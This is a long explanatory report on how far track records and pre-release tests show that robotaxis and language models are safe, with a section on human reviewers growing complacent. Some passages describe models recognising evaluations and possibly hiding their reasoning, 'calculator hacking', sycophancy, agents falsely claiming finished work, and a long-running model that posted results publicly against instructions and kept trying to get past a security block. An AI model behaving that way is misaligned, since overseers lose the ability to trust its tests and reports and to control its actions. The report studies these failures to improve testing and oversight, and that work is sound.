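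In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for software fixes and further monitoring, but the cars stayed on the road. Weeks earlier, with the federal investigation already open, California had expanded Waymo's permitted area to the entire Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

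Another fault in Waymo's cars came to light after more than 220 million miles. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed down but still drove into a flooded stretch of road in Texas. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day, and four days later it began recalling 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

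The strictest response followed a change in the cars' operational profile. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, a Waymo engineering director says construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both later caused problems. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway trips in May, then recalled 3,871 cars, and resumed freeway trips in July.

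Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its system could drive, but three days later it happened three more times, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports. At the earlier rate, there would have been a 5% chance of two weeks without an incident even if the restriction did nothing. Waymo therefore needed at least about two weeks without an incident before it could trust the fix.

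On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped its freeway trips in other states too, but its cars still drive on ordinary streets. At about 4 million miles a week, they had probably driven well over 300 million miles by the date of the ban. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the company's record of 95% fewer serious crashes did not prevent the ban. That record had little bearing on freeway safety, because the comparison behind it covers only surface streets. In the two-city model, freeways would count as a new city. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem even if they had included freeways, because none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision.

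A further recall, filed on 19 November, concerned a rarer fault. On 8 May a Waymo stopped for police officers directing traffic at an intersection. Passing vehicles then hid the signalling officer from its sensors, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September, four months after the crash. The company knows of no other crash with this cause, so a fleet half the size might well not have had one yet.

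In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise lost its driverless permits because of the crash, which Teoh and colleagues count as one of two that were enough to shut down a driverless programme. Cruise's earlier record is hard to judge because companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes involving Cruise that they considered at least possibly serious enough for a police report, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

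### Routes, remote staff and software updates

The good record comes from favourable conditions. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where they are allowed to operate today. The cities in Waymo's comparison have no appreciable snow. Jacobs notes that half of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo's comparison adjusts for district but not for time of day. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of matched accidents in which automated cars did better than human drivers in most situations, but had about five times as many accidents at dawn and dusk and twice as many while turning.

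The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the average is still the right comparison, because the cars replace trips by all kinds of drivers.

Waymo's crash rate also reflects the work of its remote staff. A car in an unusual situation can contact a person for more information, which Waymo says is part of the reason it could expand safely. The machines that came before Therac-25 had a similar hidden dependence on their interlocks. If Waymo gave each remote worker many more cars, part of the old record would no longer apply, even if the software stayed the same.

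Outsiders can check crash counts better than mileage, because companies must legally report crashes but can choose whether to publish their mileage. A company with a poor crash rate can therefore hide it by not publishing its mileage. Teoh and colleagues read every crash report by hand, but this becomes impractical as fleets grow, and they call the method unsustainable.

Waymo also pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. No single version has driven all 271 million miles. But a new version can build its own record quickly, because few other AI systems get so much exposure in so little time. In its first 4 million miles, about a week's driving, a version no better than the average human driver would have about 15 injury crashes instead of Waymo's usual three. A version that had twice as many injury crashes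 as its predecessor would probably be noticeable after about a month. For serious injuries, the 3/n bound drops below the human rate after 14 million miles without such a crash, which takes three and a half weeks. For deaths, it takes 275 million miles without one, or about 16 months, and Waymo may well have replaced the software by then.

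## Whether test results for language models hold after release

A popular language model accumulates use even faster than a fleet of robotaxis. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users asks one question a week, a model that fails on one question in ten million will fail about 120 times that week. Its developer may have tested it on only a few thousand questions before release, so the developer has to predict failures that were very unlikely to come up in the test.

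### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by measuring how likely the model is to fail on it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can lead to a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A tester who asks that question once will almost certainly record a pass. The paper calls the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers or, for one particular answer, calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities.

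A few questions with unusually high elicitation probabilities often carry much of the risk. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−log Q(n) = C n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. On suitable axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

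Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in a test of 1,000 questions, Q(100) is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. By the formula, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n, to about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour, although no question in the test had a chance much above 0.01%. Many questions with tiny probabilities can also add up to a large overall risk.

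The team tested the method on Anthropic's models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test questions instead of only the ten worst, was too low in 72% of cases. The team also varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the average forecast error in that test was 5 percentage points.

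A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for deciding whether to release a model. If a forecast of 30 failures a day were off by up to that much, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 300. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, whereas a billion real questions is a million times more than 1,000 test questions. Because only ten values determine the line, one odd question can change its slope. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix of questions changes, for example because attackers adapt to the model.

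### Forecasts checked against real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, addresses the operational profile by testing new models on real conversations. The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades these replies, and the share of bad ones is the forecast. After the release, the same grader assesses the new model's real replies to check the forecast. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

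The team compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across nine kinds of forbidden content, there were 13 cases in which a new release changed the real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the usual test did so in 7, about as often as guessing would. Both methods predicted a drop in sexual content when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

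The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. The forecasts OpenAI filed before the release did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin. Williams and colleagues improved the method after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, and later corrected errors in the comparison data. The final figures are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a forecast made entirely in advance.

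The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the live system. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The kidney model in Toronto likewise failed its silent trial mainly because of a file format, rather than a difference in patients.

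Even this method can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (its chance of appearing is about 10%). They also searched about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after release, assuming that the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At one question per user per week, a problem just below that limit could occur 34,000 times a week.

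Outsiders can't test models on OpenAI's private conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average. Williams and colleagues reported errors of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times larger for failures typical of agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, than for other failures. People rarely gave chat models long jobs with tools in 2023, so WildChat contains few situations in which these failures could occur.

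### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests can remain informative about behaviour in use only if testers take into account that the AI may behave strategically.

The best-known measurement of evaluation awareness comes from part of the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the share of alignment tests (tests for behaviour such as deception or sabotage) in which o3's reasoning mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that this stage came before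 any safety training and contained no alignment tests, so the rise was a by-product of training the model to solve problems. OpenAI has also seen more reasoning about graders and oversight while training newer models.

OpenAI reports that o3's awareness of oversight affected how often it misbehaved, but not always for the better. In several tests, misbehaviour stayed frequent while reasoning about oversight increased. In another, which offers a model a reason to falsify records, later training cut the share of runs with reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down. The low misbehaviour rate is good evidence of how the model will behave after release if it became more honest, but almost worthless otherwise. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which happened.

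Williams and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising tests in different settings:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GPT-5.2 call classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Reasoning concerns graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

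The top row measures what the model can detect when someone asks it directly, not what it usually considers while working. Still, at those rates, a model that misbehaved whenever it did not class a situation as a test would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations but in only 1 of 10,000 scheming tests, so its test record would be a poor guide to its behavior in real use. There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this, but ruling it out requires tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. The simulated conversations come close.

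Independent testers have also encountered this problem in 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its findings on each model it has assessed. In May, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In February, it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without listing a reason. In July, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. A separate Apollo study that month found that the training that developers use for released models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. The study describes visible misbehaviour as falling in the newest models, but this finding is a reason not to take the decline entirely at face value.

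### Testing an agent that can't tell the difference

If testers can keep an agent from knowing whether a task is real, even a badly motivated agent has a reason to behave. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) model this situation mathematically in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. The agent may have goals that conflict with its owner's, and the owner can't punish or restrict it, only run tests and obscure which tasks are real. If the owner commits to a testing procedure in advance, the tests can expose a misaligned agent before deployment or discipline its behaviour afterwards. In the baseline version, outlined in a University of Oxford talk abstract, the owner does all the testing before deciding whether to deploy the agent.

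A simpler invented example shows why this works. An agent faces n tests and then one real task, which it gets only if it passes every test. Misbehaving on the real task is worth 1 to the agent, behaving well on it is worth v, and never reaching it is worth nothing. Because the agent can't tell the tasks apart, it has to misbehave with the same probability q on all of them. Its expected gain is

(1 − q)^n × [q + (1 − q)v]

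If good behaviour is worth nothing to the agent (v = 0), its best choice is to misbehave with probability q = 1/(n + 1) each time. The probability that it passes every test and then misbehaves is about 1/(e(n + 1)), or 0.37% after 100 tests. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on software faults has almost the same form, because the worst fault is also one that is rare enough to be missed in testing but common enough to appear later.

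Testing works much better if the agent gets even a modest benefit, v, from doing the real task properly. With n tests, its best choice is never to misbehave once v is at least 1/(n + 1), so nine tests are enough when v = 0.1. But the example has only one real task. If an agent with v = 0 gets a million real tasks after 100 tests and nobody checks its work on them, the expected number of bad actions is about 3,700. If people keep checking its work, the real tasks also serve as tests.

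The argument fails if the agent can recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 almost always could with the scheming tests. Real use is hardest to imitate when an agent works with tools, because the tester has to reproduce files, programs and network services. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the tools' responses and a second try to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of cases. After the team gave the simulator the original record, a matching copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tested this only on coding work inside OpenAI, and a more capable model might notice differences that the second model missed.

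### Updates that passed their tests

Concern about unannounced changes in language models goes back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The June version did far worse at recognising prime numbers. Critics objected that every number in the original test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" would therefore have scored far worse without losing any ability.

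A clearer case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had done well in the company's own tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The problem was clear two days after the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

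A larger trial would probably not have prevented this, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, so the same bias affected both training and the trial. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of what is true or good for them. The company also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together.

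GPT-4o's update history could not have given much reassurance either. OpenAI counts five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. With a uniform prior, five harmless updates in a row would justify only an 86% chance that the next one is harmless.

A model's answers can also get worse because of faults in the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September of that year. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated among certain users. Another fault had gone unnoticed because a workaround from December 2024 happened to mask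 it. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Hardware interlocks on the machines before Therac-25 had similarly hidden software faults.

Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users reported. Among the reasons it gives are that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and that the tests were too noisy. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the model normally fails 20% of test questions, but fails 30% of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions go there, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, and a test would need about a million questions for this rise to be twice the standard error. If 16% go there, about 2,500 questions are enough, and a test sent only to the faulty servers needs 64. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken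 ones, and it decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

The models' track records did not protect them from these faults. Sonnet 4 had been out for about eleven weeks when the first fault appeared. Users also reported problems with the older Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with one of the later faults, and Anthropic reversed the relevant change for that model too.

### A long-running model in internal use

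Tests can also miss problems that appear when an agent works for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model misbehaved in ways its tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused its use. In one case, the model published results on a public website although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a security check blocked it.

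Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so its risk of breaking a rule depends more on how many attempts it makes than on how many tasks it is given. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a model that gives up after five attempts breaks a rule in about 0.5% of such tasks, while a model that makes 500 attempts does so in about 39%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which real ones aren't, since a model can learn from each one. A clean record on short tasks, even if accurate, can therefore be very misleading about long ones.

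OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because actions that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue, so its value depends partly on how carefully users respond. OpenAI then restored limited access.

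The evidence for the new safeguards is encouraging but thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test covered only known misbehaviour, so it provides little evidence about new kinds. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It doesn't say how many hours the model worked in that time, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is.

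The episode supports releasing a new model in small steps. The failures came to light during limited use under close monitoring, before OpenAI expanded access. But the company had allowed even this limited use based on tests that missed important failures.

### Do incidents cluster in new models?

The GPT-4o update caused trouble within days, and calculator hacking first appeared with a new model, GPT-5.1, but Anthropic's faults affected models that had already been in service for some time. A list of incidents can't show whether new models fail more often, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and a company chose to publish.

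As with recalls of medical devices, a new model may have more reported incidents simply because people use it more. New models may also attract closer attention, and customers may give them harder and longer tasks. The published accounts of these incidents don't include the exposure figures needed to correct for this, so nobody outside the companies can calculate incident rates by model age.

The closest published evidence covers common misbehaviour in chat, not serious incidents. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each category of misbehaviour while each model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's service than it changed when the next model took over. The most volatile categories changed most when a new model took over. Both results are uncertain because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while they were in use. The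 results suggest that large changes are most likely when a new model is released, but that existing models also need regular checks.

### What the developer's longer record adds

Few language models stay in service long enough to build a record of many years, but their developers have been releasing models for much longer. Williams and colleagues' figures show how much one model's record can reveal about the next. The table gives the rates of six kinds of forbidden content in real use, per 100,000 replies:

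| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate rose 14 times and fell 13 times across all nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model. Eight of the rises were by half or more. Changes in what users asked must explain some of this, and some of the differences are too small to matter. But the figures don't support the idea that a new release is usually at least as safe as the last one in every respect.

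In the two-version calculation, φ is the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. If someone used 13 out of 27, or 0.48, as φ, the old record would be almost useless. With the earlier target of one failure in 10,000 tasks, the new version would need about 34,000 tasks without a failure, slightly more than the 30,000 that the 3/n bound requires with no old record. This reading is harsh because the calculation counts even a tiny rise in the failure rate as worse. But a developer who claims a φ of 0.99 needs better evidence than a general history of progress.

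An older model's record is more useful for estimating roughly how common a known failure will be. For GPT-5.4, the rates in 9 of the 20 categories were within a factor of 1.5 of those for GPT-5.2, which is close enough for planning how many reviewers to hire. That record can't reveal a kind of failure the older model never had, but Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

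A developer can learn about a model's common failures within weeks of release. The sample of about 700,000 replies for GPT-5.4 came from its second and third weeks in use. A failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies would appear about 70 times in such a sample, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about a quarter. A customer with 10,000 tasks of its own would expect to see that failure only once, so most customers depend on what the developer publishes.

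Developers also build up a record, across models, of how quickly they notice and reverse their mistakes. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within about two days of the full release. Anthropic took about a month to release its first fixes, for faults that initially affected far fewer requests. Detection time matters as much as the failure rate, since a fault that causes 100 bad answers a day does the same total harm in 30 days as one that causes 1,000 a day in three. Outsiders know little about how quickly developers catch mistakes beyond what companies choose to publish.

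## How people's checking changes as a system proves reliable

People tend to check an AI system less carefully once it has a good record, a pattern known as automation complacency. Developers and customers can catch mistakes only if someone is looking for them, so this complacency can cancel much of the benefit of a more reliable system.

Suppose an agent that prepares payments gets 1 task in 100 wrong, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Out of 10,000 tasks, 100 go wrong and 10 errors get past the reviewers. A new version makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 30% of them. Out of 10,000 tasks, 10 now go wrong and 7 errors get through, so a 90% drop in errors has reduced undetected errors by only 30%. If the reviewers stopped checking altogether, 10 errors would get through, as many as before the improvement.

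Checking less can still be the right decision. Suppose a careful check takes one minute and an undetected error takes five hours to fix. Checking a task then saves an average of 2.7 minutes of repair work with the old version, but only about 16 seconds with the new one, which is less than the check takes. The company should then stop checking every task, unless an error takes more than about 18 hours to fix. It gains much less if reviewers still open every task but catch only 30% of the errors, since a careful check of one task in three would catch as many.

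### Experiments with reliable automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine detected substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with an alternating routine did.

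Some of the routines with constant reliability were unreliable, so the comparison is more evidence about steady performance than about good performance. The effect disappeared when people only had to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to depend on divided attention. An office worker who approves an agent's payments between other jobs has divided attention too.

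People may overlook extremely rare failures even when monitoring is their only task. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm. Trust in the system fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. An overlooked failure can therefore make the next one easier to overlook, because the person remembers it as another success.

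People do not always check automation less carefully when it is more reliable. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people watch displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People detected failures about equally well on all of them, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly. A heavier workload made detection worse. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust a group of automated displays as a whole. If so, people might keep checking a reliable tool but trust an unreliable one too much. The experiment compared displays that people watched at the same time, so it can't show how their checking of one system changes over months.

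*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) is the main challenge to the laboratory results. It tested the "lumberjack" model, which predicts that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but makes its failures harder to handle (taller trees fall harder). Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full power plant simulator. More automation increased the crews' awareness of the situation and did not worsen their handling of failures.

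In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the plant's valves had failed, while the automated system guiding the crews kept working. This is a strong objection because such an experiment can't show how people cope when the automation itself fails. The experiment also had only eight crews per condition, and the crews' own ratings suggested the predicted problem. Wickens and colleagues concede that the 18 studies behind their model included few professionals in realistic settings, so the size of the effect in skilled crews remains uncertain.

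### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without automation. This matters for AI because reviewers are looking for the system's errors, and a better system makes fewer of them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search images somewhat like those at airport security. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

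*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how often mammographers missed the same cancers in clinical work and in a set where cancers were common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items that covered a much wider range of frequencies.

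| Study | Share missed when common | Share missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (target in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% (in 50%) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (in 50%) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Mammographers | 12% (set with many cancers) | 30% (clinical work) |
| Baggage game | 8% (items above 1%) | 73% (items below 0.15%) |

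The rare-target effect doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of rarer errors. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would miss 350 targets in 10,000 images when half the images contain one, but only 30 when 1 in 100 does. At the game's miss rates, though, people would miss an item 8 times in 10,000 bags if it appeared in 1% of them, and about 11 times if it appeared in only 0.15%. The game's rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may be due to how easy they were to recognise.

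Fleck and Mitroff argue that many of the misses in these experiments are slips of the hand. People get used to pressing "absent", answer too fast and realise a moment later that they saw the target. When people could correct themselves, the difference in misses between common and rare targets was not statistically significant. That comparison involved only ten people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The practical lesson for people reviewing an AI's payments is to allow a short delay between approving a payment and sending it, so that they can correct a slip.

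Slips probably explain fewer misses in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, compared with under three seconds per image in their experiment, and they cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. The later mammography result conflicts with that study, but it concerns doctors reading scans without AI, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors who check a program's findings.

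Another explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) regularly interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers could randomly assign how rare the targets were but not whose mind wandered.

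If both explanations are partly right, the time a reviewer spends on each task is a poor measure of care. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering faster just before they missed a target. In the study by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered took longer over images without a target. A company that flags only hurried reviews would overlook a reviewer who spends a long time on each task while thinking about something else.

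### Drivers after a month with partial automation

Partly automated cars let researchers observe how the same people behave as they get used to a system. The driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) summarises a four-week trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane.

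*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The second comparison exaggerates the change over time, because people rarely take both hands off the wheel when driving manually.

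IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* reports that 29 volunteers in a later study were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, and that most grew more distracted with use. In IIHS's own, more cautious account, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, distraction increased over time for some drivers, while others were more distracted with the system from the start. The system's good record can't have caused that initial distraction, because those drivers had not yet experienced it.

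Reminders to pay attention can also fail. Many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned when its attention reminders would appear. Similarly, people may click an "approve" button without checking what they are approving.

These studies measure attention, not missed failures. A driver who glances away on an empty road may look back in time for the next junction. But the studies show that habits can change within weeks, when even a month of one person's driving gives little evidence of how often the system fails dangerously.

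### Programmers who stop approving each step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, has the largest set of data on people supervising AI agents. By default, users must approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

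Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

These figures could mean that people become complacent and stop examining what the agent does after a few hundred sessions without a serious problem. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Complacency could explain that finding, but so could experienced developers giving better instructions.

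Anthropic favors a different interpretation, that users change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step can reject a bad one before the agent takes it, and so seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Programming suits this method unusually well because people can run and test the finished code. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

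The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users don't simply stop watching, but it is weaker evidence that they catch more errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Most interruptions may therefore have little to do with catching an error. Turns also differ in length. If experienced users' turns contain three times as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of turns means they interrupt less often per action than beginners do.

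The users with the most sessions probably also differ from those with the fewest. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Someone who disliked the agent's work would probably have quit long before that, so the rise could appear even if no individual user became more trusting. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that beginners may approve each action only because that is the default setting.

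Other figures from the study are just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have needed to intervene less because the agent had improved. On Anthropic's interface for outside software developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. People can't easily approve every step of a long job, but they are then less involved where an error may be harder to find.

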